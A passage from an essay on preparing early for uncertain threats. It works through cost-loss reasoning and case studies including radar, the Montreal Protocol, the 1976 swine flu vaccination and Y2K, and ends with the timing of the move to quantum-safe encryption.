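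| Cost of averting a loss of 30 | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare if *p* is above 3.3% | Prepare | Prepare |
| 10 | Prepare if *p* is above 33% | Prepare | Prepare |
| 20 | Prepare if *p* is above 67% | Prepare | Don't prepare |

With only these two options, minimax regret means preparing whenever the cost is less than half the loss. An expected-value calculation gives the same answer if the threat is 50 percent likely. Under minimax regret, people would also prepare now rather than wait a year for the study, although waiting is better if the threat is really only 20 percent likely. If they can buy part of a protection, the rule leads to a compromise. For a protection that costs 20, they should buy a third, which limits their regret to about 6.7 whether or not the threat is real.

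*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies the rule to a problem in which experts disagree about both facts and values. It combines six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent a year, which set how much less a future cost counts than a present one. It compares the best policy for each of the 42 combinations, plus a policy of doing nothing. Under most of the paper's assumptions about costs and damage, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret kept warming below 2°C. A planner could choose that policy without deciding which model was right.

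The answer still depends on which possibilities the planner lists. Once a threat is on the list, maximin and minimax regret give it full weight however unlikely it is, so a planner who included every mugger's story would pay every mugger. Sunstein cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's answer that only credible threats should count. But deciding which threats are credible requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

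## Which early preparations paid off?

Governments and scientists have often had to make such rough judgements. In the four cases below, people began working on a protection before they knew whether they would need it or exactly what it would have to stop, and the protection later helped. Other factors also contributed to each good outcome, so judging how much the preparation helped requires some comparison with what would have happened without it.

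### British radar

In the Royal Air Force's 1934 exercises, most of the bombers reached their targets without meeting a fighter. The Air Ministry set up a committee on air defence under the chemist Henry Tizard and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether a radio "death ray" could stop an aircraft. He replied that it couldn't, but that radio might detect one. According to UKSSDC's *1935*, his memo of 12 February 1935 combined two techniques researchers already used, one for measuring the distance to reflecting layers in the upper atmosphere and one for finding the direction of thunderstorms.

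The ministry's scientists wanted £10,000 to develop the idea. Hugh Dowding, who controlled the RAF's research money, insisted on a practical demonstration first, according to Penley's *Early Radar History*. On 26 February, Watson-Watt's team used a BBC transmitter to detect a bomber up to 8 miles away, and Dowding released the money.

Dowding had asked for proof that the protection would work, not that the threat was real. Germany did not publicly admit to having an air force until the following month. The test took only two weeks to arrange, so waiting for it barely delayed the defence.

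The radar defence took years to build. Four scientists had moved to a test site on the Suffolk coast by May 1935, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*. In December the Treasury approved £60,000 for the first five stations, which the ministry hoped to have working by the next summer. Spotlight Magazine's *the birth of radar* counts only three stations by 1937, but 20 by 1939. From 1936, RAF officers practised directing fighters from the ground with simulated radar reports, so they had worked out how to use radar information before most of the stations existed.

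By the summer of 1940, the radar stations could detect high-flying aircraft about 100 miles away. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour takes 30 minutes to cover that distance, and a fighter needed roughly 15 to 20 minutes to take off and climb high enough to meet it. The 8-mile range of the first test would have given pilots less than two and a half minutes. Without radar, the RAF would have had to keep fighters in the air all day and hope they were in the right place. Before the war, the RAF did very well if 30 to 50 percent of its fighter flights found the bombers. Historians put the average during the Battle of Britain at around 90 percent.

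Radar alone would not have achieved this, and Britain's years of practice were as important as the masts. Germany also had working radar in 1939 but had not yet built a national system for directing fighters with it. In December 1941, American radar operators in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor when they were still more than 130 miles away, but the officer who took their call assumed the planes were American.

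Britain also had good fighters, factories that built them faster than Germany's, and an enemy who made mistakes. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, decided that attacks on the radar stations were not working and turned to bombing cities. Researchers at the University of York estimated in 2020 that if Britain's real chance of winning was 50 percent, an earlier German campaign concentrated on airfields would have cut it to less than 10 percent. Radar therefore did not guarantee victory, though it is hard to see how such a small fighter force could have won without it. Radar was also much less useful at first against the night raids that followed, which killed more than 40,000 people.

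### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Laboratory experiments supported the chemistry. But in 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that no model had predicted.

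Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, on 16 September 1987, while scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or changing winds had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The negotiators had deliberately based the treaty on the general theory that chlorine from CFCs depletes ozone, rather than on the hole. Research aircraft were flying through the hole that same month, and their measurements soon pointed strongly to chlorine.

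The treaty was an easy decision by the cost-loss rule. The year after the signing, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, signing was worthwhile if the theory had more than about a 0.6 percent chance of being right. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, raising the threshold to only 1.5 percent. The agency's method gave a lot of weight to people not yet born, but the benefits of acting alone would still have exceeded the cost unless the agency had overstated them more than sixtyfold. So the United States, unlike the firms and countries in the models of racing, had good reason to hold back whatever the others did.

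The main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years, so a late start would have been very hard to make up for. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000. The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, nearly 80 years after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

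The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of whether the treaty worked. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026), the US ocean and weather agency, attributes the larger loss to the weather and says the long-term recovery is still on track. Comparing the hole in the same year at current and former chlorine levels is more informative. At former levels, the 2025 hole would have been more than a million square miles larger.

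Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting substances and production grew by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

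The simulation assumes that governments would have let CFC production grow by 3 percent a year, to ten times its 1987 level by 2065, while the ozone layer disappeared. More likely, they would have signed a treaty a few years later, once evidence from Antarctica had shown what caused the hole. The 1987 treaty only required countries to halve production by the late 1990s, and it was 1990 before they agreed to end it. So the simulation measures the value of controlling CFCs at all, which is much greater than the value of having signed before the cause of the hole was known. The treaty still made a difference over a shorter period. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated in 2015 that without it, the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013.

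Cheap substitutes for CFCs explain much of why countries kept to the Montreal Protocol and soon made it stricter, but those substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when they seemed likely. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made it hard for producers there to take over the market and so kept the replacement share low.

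### South Korea's tests

In 2015, a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, to South Korea. It infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and 38 of them died. No test kit had official approval, so hospitals and private laboratories had to use products sold only for research. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that officials lost time working out which of these products were accurate and safe.

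The government responded with a rule that lets officials authorise unlicensed test kits in an emergency. The rule did not depend on knowing which disease would come next. The country also spent more on general preparation. Lee (2020), in *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*, reports that the budget for infectious diseases rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016. The increase, about $1.50 per person, also paid for antiviral drugs, protective equipment and vaccine research.

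Officials first used the rule in 2016, for the Zika virus. According to Park and colleagues, it took them about 60 days to get kits authorised and private laboratories ready. For COVID-19, the same procedures took 10 days. Officials invited applications from manufacturers on 28 January 2020, eight days after the country's first case. By 7 February, 47 medical institutions had started testing, and the country could do 20,000 tests a day, up from 2,000.

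Officials had 29 days of warning between the first Korean case and 18 February, when they reported the first case in a huge outbreak at a church in Daegu. If they had again needed 60 days, private laboratories would have started on 28 March, a month after daily cases peaked.

The United States had an emergency authorisation rule from 2004 and authorised its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, the same day as South Korea. By 25 February it had tested 425 cases, compared with more than 35,000 in South Korea. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, attributes the difference to the rules' origins. American officials wrote theirs after the anthrax attacks of 2001, mainly to get drugs to people quickly, while South Korea designed its rule for mass testing. This is probably only part of the explanation, since the first American kits were also faulty. The Korean rule did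 not cover vaccines, however, and South Korea was much slower than the United States to authorise them.

By 13 July 2020, South Korea had reported only 289 deaths in a population of 51 million. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Policy Review and Modeling Analysis of Mitigation Measures* that the country's measures had cut transmission by 90 percent. In their model, a cut of only 70 percent would have led to more than 1,200 deaths by mid-May, instead of 260, and a cut of only 50 percent would have led to more than 1.7 million infections. But these figures are for the whole response, including masks, distancing and contact tracing, and the model can't separate the effect of testing.

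Dighe, Cattarino and colleagues (2020), in *Response to COVID-19 in South Korea and implications for lifting stringent interventions*, also could not credit any one measure. The epidemic was small and concentrated, with 39 percent of cases linked to the Daegu church. People moved around 38 percent less in late February, well before the strictest national advice. South Korea also had more hospital beds per person than almost any other country, and most people wore masks. Japan had a mild early epidemic too, although *An Examination on the Transmission of COVID-19* rates its measures as only moderately effective.

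There is therefore strong evidence that preparation made testing faster, but much weaker evidence on how many lives this saved. According to *COVID-19 in South Korea*, many experts thought the country had not done enough to prepare, and it had still not built the specialised infectious-disease hospitals.

### Coronavirus vaccines

SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012 gave scientists working on vaccines before 2020 reason to expect another coronavirus outbreak, though they did not know which virus would cause it. Coronaviruses enter cells using a "spike" protein that changes shape in the process. A vaccine generally works better if it presents the earlier shape to the immune system. In 2017, a team that included Barney Graham and Jason McLellan reported that changing two of the protein's building blocks held the MERS spike in that shape. The same change worked on the spikes of other coronaviruses.

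Other researchers were working on messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that tells cells which proteins to make. Injected mRNA tended to cause inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a small chemical change to the molecule could largely prevent this.

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new virus in January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after the sequence came out. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years in the 1960s.

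Hussain Lalani and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the US government had put at least $31.9 billion into mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, only $337 million of it before the pandemic. One team estimated that all COVID-19 vaccines saved 14.4 million lives in their first year alone, while another estimated about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024. If the early research accounted for only 1 percent of the lower figure, it saved 25,000 lives at a cost to the US government of about $13,500 each. This leaves out what other governments and companies spent, and the cost of research on vaccines that never worked.

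Karikó and Weissman's discovery probably made a large difference to how well the vaccines worked. The German company CureVac tested an mRNA vaccine with the stabilised spike but without their chemical change. It was about 48 percent effective, compared with about 95 percent for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. CureVac also used a lower dose and tested its vaccine later, against newer variants, so the chemical change may not explain the whole gap.

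The early research explains less of the speed. By the end of 2020, regulators had also authorised a vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca, which did not use the stabilised spike, and a Chinese vaccine made by the old method of killing the virus. Governments had paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and trials produced results within months because so many people were catching the disease. Some vaccine would therefore probably have been available by early 2021 even without mRNA. But the Oxford team had already tried its method in a MERS vaccine, so it too had a head start from earlier coronavirus research.

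### What the successes have in common

We can't tell from four successes how often early preparation works. The same features could have been present in preparations that failed or that may never have been needed, such as some of the computer repairs before the year 2000. But the successes help explain why acting early was a reasonable bet.

In each case, people understood the basic mechanism before they spent much money. They knew how radio waves reflect, how chlorine destroys ozone, how to detect a virus's genes and how coronaviruses enter cells, but they did not know whether Germany would attack, what had caused the Antarctic hole or which virus would come next. In terms of the cost-loss rule, they had good evidence about how much harm protection could prevent but were uncertain how likely they were to need it.

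Three of the protections were also useful against a whole class of threats. Radar could detect any country's bombers, the Korean rule covered any infectious disease, and the change to the spike worked on several coronaviruses. A broad protection is much more likely to be needed. Suppose ten viruses each have an independent 3 percent chance of causing an epidemic in the next decade, and a protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. A protection against only one of the viruses isn't worth buying, but one that works against all ten is, because the chance of at least one epidemic is 26 percent. The Montreal Protocol was narrower, but because CFCs also trap heat, getting rid of them would have slowed global warming even if they had been harmless to ozone.

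Preparation time mattered in all four cases, but the timescales differed. Radar took five years to become an effective defence, mRNA vaccines took 15 years from Karikó and Weissman's discovery, and the ozone layer needs decades to recover. South Korean officials needed 10 days instead of 60, a much smaller saving, but it was enough because their warning time fell between the two. They had got faster by using their system on a smaller threat first, much as the RAF had practised with simulated radar and the vaccine researchers had worked on MERS.

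## Which early preparations were wasted, and how can one tell?

The coronavirus researchers had prepared for a kind of virus that later came, but in 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that didn't happen. Waste is usually harder to recognise than this, because a preparation that works can also end with nothing happening.

### The swine flu campaign

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died after going on an overnight hike while ill. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in four of the men, including the one who died. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it.

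*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, reconstructs what happened next. By March, officials knew that 13 recruits had fallen ill and that up to 500 had caught the virus, so it could pass from person to person. They also knew that doctors and laboratories had looked for it across the United States and abroad and had found no spread between people outside Fort Dix.

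CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most members seem to have put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not share these figures. Few expected a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918. If a member saw a 20 percent chance of a pandemic, and a 20 percent chance that a pandemic would be that severe, the chance of a second 1918 was 4 percent. If both figures were 2 percent, it was 1 in 2,500.

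These doubts disappeared as the advice passed to more senior officials. The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". On 24 March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

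By the cost-loss rule, this was a reasonable bet. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, it was worth $135 million when the chance of a pandemic like 1957's was above about 4 percent, or the chance of one like 1968's was above about 7 percent. Both percentages are within the range the experts had in mind.

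But in March Ford approved both buying the vaccine and giving it to the public, and only the purchase was urgent. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, so they needed an order within about two weeks. The decision to vaccinate people could have waited. Sencer estimated that the vaccine itself would account for $100 million of the cost, so most of the money would have bought a stockpile that the government could use or keep.

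At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed a stockpile because the vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, and air travellers could spread flu across the country faster than that. This was a good reason to begin vaccinating early, but people who want to begin early can still say what would change their minds, as Alexander had asked.

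Reassuring evidence came in over the following months. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak. Meanwhile, insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and Congress agreed in August that the government would handle any claims for injury. Vaccination began on 1 October.

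In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that usually starts in the legs and moves upwards, after a flu injection. CDC showed no interest in a single case. Denton Peterson, the state's immunisation officer, searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the syndrome after flu vaccination. Within a week he heard of three more patients, one of whom had died. CDC then surveyed neurologists in eleven states, and the government suspended the campaign on 16 December.

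According to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?*, vaccinated adults were 9.5 times as likely as others to develop the syndrome. Because it is so rare, this meant only about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, a figure CDC's *Historical Vaccine Concerns* also gives. An expert committee's later report, published by the National Academies Press, concluded that the vaccine had probably caused the extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at one in two million, which implies about 20 deaths among 40 million people. Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* mentions a reported 25 deaths. The recruit at Fort Dix was the only person known to have died of swine flu in the outbreak. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

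These rates allow a rough estimate of the value of Alexander's question. Vaccinating all of the roughly 200 million Americans would have caused about 100 deaths. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans. Suppose that in a similar pandemic, vaccination would have saved 35,000 lives if it was finished beforehand, and 25,000 if it began only at the first outbreak. Vaccinating everyone in advance would then have led to fewer expected deaths than waiting if the chance of a pandemic was above about 1 percent.

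In March nearly every expert would have put the chance higher than that, though by October it may well have been lower. Officials couldn't revise the odds because they had never written any down. Ford's advisers had told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability "unknown", which was still true in the autumn.

Congress's auditors recommended that such programmes be formally reviewed at fixed points. Sencer replied that officials had reconsidered the programme in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg thought a review would achieve little unless the planners had first listed their assumptions, the deadline for each decision and the evidence that would change it.

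In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Millar defend the campaign they ran. They argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that the vaccine's risk would have looked tiny beside a real epidemic. They are right, and this supports the decision to make the vaccine. But they concede that the decision to start injecting it, based on the Fort Dix outbreak alone, is open to "serious question and debate".

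### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a uranium atom can split. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that a bomb might need only a small amount of a rare form of uranium. They wrote that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, so the best reply to a German one would be the threat to use another.

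The fear had some basis, because the German army started a uranium project in 1939. In 1942, however, German officials concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and their scientists continued mainly with research on a reactor, which they never got to work. The American project became a vast industrial effort that same year. It cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war.

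In the terms of the two-firm example, A hurried because it expected B to finish, but B had nearly given up. A also did little to check. The project's military head, General Leslie Groves, didn't set up a mission to investigate the German work until late 1943. The mission, called Alsos, followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944 its scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a leading German physicist had left behind in Strasbourg, which showed that German research was still at an early, experimental stage. Some officials suspected a trick. Groves was not fully satisfied until the spring of 1945, when Allied troops captured the scientists, their uranium and their unfinished reactor.

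In his 1947 book *Alsos*, Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb, because the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the work in Britain before moving to Los Alamos, left the project at the end of 1944. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he explained that he had worked on the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one, and that this reason no longer applied. He had also been shocked to hear Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

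Rotblat asked his colleagues why they were staying. Many wanted to find out whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Some expected it to save American lives in the war against Japan, and others worried about their careers. Leo Szilard, who had drafted most of Einstein's letter, also stayed, but in July 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. About 70 scientists signed it.

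The project was unnecessary as protection against a German bomb. It was still a sensible precaution in 1940 if an Allied bomb would have deterred Germany from using one. Suppose a German bomb would have cost the Allies $100 billion. Spending $2 billion to prevent that loss was worthwhile if its probability was above 2 percent. But Rotblat came to believe that Hitler would have ordered the destruction of London from his bunker whatever the consequences for Germany. If so, an Allied bomb would have averted much less of the loss, and the probability of a German bomb would have had to be much higher to justify the spending.

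After Strasbourg, this justification no longer applied. Most of those who continued cited the war with Japan instead. Historians still disagree about whether the bomb shortened that war by much. The project also created a weapon that other governments then wanted, and a fair assessment has to count that among its harms.

### Missiles and flu drugs

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, which showed that it could also build rockets to reach the United States. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that it could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962, but it turned out to have a couple of dozen at most. Many people had read the estimates of what Soviet factories could make as predictions of what the Soviet government would do.

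President Eisenhower doubted that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, partly because of photographs from spy planes. The planes were secret, so he could not use the photographs to reassure the public, and they had covered only part of the Soviet Union. In August 1960, a reconnaissance satellite photographed more Soviet territory in one mission than all the earlier spy-plane flights combined. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap that autumn and won. Within weeks of taking office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there didn't seem to be one.

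The build-up went on anyway. According to the journalist David Halberstam, some of Kennedy's advisers argued that about 450 missiles would protect the country as well as 950. McNamara agreed, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could propose to Congress without getting "murdered", so the number was chosen partly to protect the administration from its critics.

The British government stockpiled oseltamivir, a flu drug sold as Tamiflu, without knowing how much good it would do. Officials were right to expect a pandemic, and one came in 2009, though it was milder than they had feared. The National Audit Office reported in 2013 that the health department had spent £424 million on Tamiflu since 2006. The department had written off £74 million of that because the health service had not kept proper records of how it stored the packs during the pandemic.

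For years Roche, the maker of the flu drug Tamiflu, did not release the full reports of its trials. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, eventually obtained them. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and made some patients vomit. It found no good evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital.

Defenders of the stockpile cited a study, published the same year, of about 29,000 patients hospitalized with the 2009 virus. Those who took this kind of drug were 19 percent less likely to die. But doctors had chosen whom to treat, so the treated patients may have differed in other ways, and Roche had helped pay for the study. The drug may still save some very sick people. The trials could not settle that because they mostly enrolled patients who were otherwise healthy.

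On the Cochrane figures alone, giving the drug to 15 million people in a pandemic would prevent about 10 million days of illness, at roughly £40 a day. That might be worth buying, but it is very different from saving thousands of lives. If *L* in the cost-loss rule is small, a high price isn't justified even when a pandemic is certain. Dowding was asking about *L* when he insisted on a demonstration of radar before releasing the money, whereas British officials bought the drug without seeing the full results.

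### When nothing happens

Swine flu is an unusually clear case of wasted preparation because most Americans never had the vaccine and still didn't catch the disease. If everyone had been vaccinated in time, people might have credited the vaccine for the same quiet winter. This difficulty is known as the preparedness paradox. Preparation that averts a threat looks unnecessary, because the threat looks as if it never existed.

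Suppose that a threat is real with probability *p*, that a real threat would certainly do harm if nobody prepared, and that the preparation stops it with probability *e*. If people prepare and no harm follows, the chance that the threat was real is

*pe* / (*pe* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 50 percent and *e* at 90 percent, the chance that the threat was real is 47 percent after a quiet outcome, so people have learned almost nothing from it. If the preparation was nearly useless, with *e* at 10 percent, the chance falls to 9 percent. The better the protection, the less anyone can learn from a quiet outcome, and people have to look for other evidence.

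The standard test case is the repair of computers before the year 2000. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that consultants had invented the problem.

Preparations for the year 2000 computer bug addressed a real problem, because some computers had already failed. In the mid-1990s, the tills at a grocery shop in Michigan crashed repeatedly when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000. Engineers could also trigger failures by setting clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at a car factory in 1997, the security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out, and the machines that recorded working hours stopped. Some faults remained even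 after the repairs. The US government lost information from spy satellites for a time, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

The threat was real, but that doesn't show that it justified spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The best evidence against the spending is that Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less, or started much later, and had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money had been wasted, including much of the roughly 12 billion Australian dollars spent by his own country, Australia. He noted that small firms and schools that had done little also had little trouble. In his view, most organisations could have repaired the few essential systems beforehand and the rest when they failed.

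Defenders of the repairs reply that countries that spent less also relied less on old computers and ran software that American companies had already corrected. Those that started late could copy methods others had paid to develop. Defenders add that some of the countries that spent less probably did more work than they reported, and that their governments had little reason to publicise failures.

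These replies weaken the comparison between countries, but they do less to explain why unprepared small firms in rich countries managed so well. However, those firms mostly had simple, recent machines, and a shop can write receipts by hand for a day, so their success is weak evidence about banks or power stations.

The comparison also measures only the value of extra spending, not whether any repairs were worthwhile. Suppose one country spends $100 per person and has failures that cost $1, while another spends $20 and has failures that cost $5. The first country wasted money by spending $80 more to avoid $4 of damage. But without any repairs, the damage might have been $200 per person, in which case the first $20 was well spent. If the second country also got $30 worth of repairs free from the first, we can learn from its success how much a follower needs to spend, but not how little the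 whole world could have spent.

The evidence is consistent with the problem being real and cautious organisations spending too much on it. Their managers had reason to overspend, because they would have taken the blame for a failure but not for an unnecessary repair.

### Counting false alarms

Single cases are hard to judge, but a large collection of them might show how often precaution is wasted. Hansen and Tickner tried this for environmental and health regulation in a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as overreactions. Much of the list came from a few authors who were critical of regulation.

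They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later science gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. Their list sorts the 88 cases as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Fears that the measles vaccine causes autism |
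| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other false alarms were the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a process that doesn't seem to occur in people; irradiated food; and a corn disease that the US Department of Agriculture expected to return in force in 1971. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

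Their work is strong evidence that critics of regulation often dismiss warnings as false alarms too soon. Almost a third of the supposed overreactions concerned real dangers, including damage to the ozone layer. The work is much weaker evidence about how often precaution is wasted. Of the 64 cases in which the risk was real, false or still unclear, four (6 percent) were false alarms. That share would rise to 31 percent if half of the unclear cases turned out to be harmless, and to 56 percent if all of them did. Science can rarely show that something is harmless, so unclear cases are likely to stay unclear for a long time.

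The definition also leaves out a common kind of waste. A rule that costs $100 million and prevents $1 million of harm is a bad one, but it doesn't count as a false alarm, because the risk exists. The list contains only precautions that somebody complained about, so it could miss false alarms that nobody noticed and many precautions that worked. It also covers regulation, where officials usually need substantial evidence before they can act. Generals and intelligence agencies often need less, and can keep their evidence secret.

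### Bad decisions and bad luck

A preparation that nobody needed may still have been the right decision, just as it can be right to insure a house that never burns down. The decision was bad only if it was a poor bet on the evidence that people had or could easily have got. Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight, it isn't obvious that the swine flu decision was wrong. That seems right about ordering the vaccine, but it is harder to defend for the injections, because officials had six months to reconsider and no agreed way of doing so.

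We can learn little about planners' judgement from one unused preparation, but more from a long series of them. If an agency prepares for ten independent threats and gives each a 10 percent chance of being real, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten are false alarms. Its estimates could therefore be sound even though critics would call it hysterical. With thirty such threats, the chance that none is real is only about 4 percent, so if that happens, the agency has probably been exaggerating. This check works only if the agency wrote down its probabilities in advance, which the vaccine committee did not do.

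It can also be reasonable to finish a preparation that nobody would now start. A protection that costs 20 and averts a loss of 30 is worth starting only if the threat is more than 67 percent likely. Once people have spent 15 of the 20, only the remaining 5 matters, so they should finish if the threat is more than 17 percent likely. Officials who carry on after learning that the threat is less likely are therefore not necessarily being stubborn, even if the same news would have been a reason not to start.

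This defence no longer held by the end of 1944. The papers from Strasbourg had made a German bomb look so unlikely that deterring one could not justify even the remaining cost, which was comparatively small because the United States had already built the main bomb factories.

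## How is preparation going for quantum code-breaking and AI hacking?

Nobody can yet say whether preparations against quantum code-breaking and AI hacking will prove successful or wasteful. Experts expected both capabilities well before either could do harm. No publicly known quantum computer can break the codes that protect most internet traffic, but AI systems that rival the best human hackers arrived in 2026.

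### What a quantum computer would break

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over lines that other people can tap. They use public-key cryptography, which depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quicker than starting from 3,233 and finding the two numbers. RSA, one of the main systems, typically uses a product 617 digits long, and no ordinary computer could find its factors in a useful time. Quantum computers work with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor such a product in a useful time. His method would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA.

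An eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic today, such as a diplomatic cable or a medical record, and store it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. Better encryption in the future can't protect copies the eavesdropper already has.

Digital signatures, which show that a software update came from its maker, rely on the same mathematics. A forger gains nothing until the machine exists, so people have longer to replace signatures, except in equipment such as satellites that engineers can't easily change later.

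### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, summed up the timing in an inequality. It adds secrecy to the earlier comparison of warning time with preparation time. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to move to new encryption, and *z* the years until the machine exists. Some data will be exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*

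Suppose the move takes 8 years.

| Data | Secrecy needed | *x* + *y* | Machine in 10 years | Machine in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card numbers | 3 years | 11 years | 1 year too late | 9 years to spare |
| Trade secrets | 10 years | 18 years | 8 years too late | 2 years to spare |
| Medical records | 50 years | 58 years | 48 years too late | 38 years too late |

If the quantum computer is 10 years away, a trade secret sent today will have only just gone stale when the computer arrives, but anything sent during the 8-year move to new encryption will still matter. Some medical records can no longer be protected. Even if the computer is 20 years away, a record that somebody copied in the past 30 years will still be sensitive when the computer can decrypt it, so starting the move now protects only records that people have yet to send.

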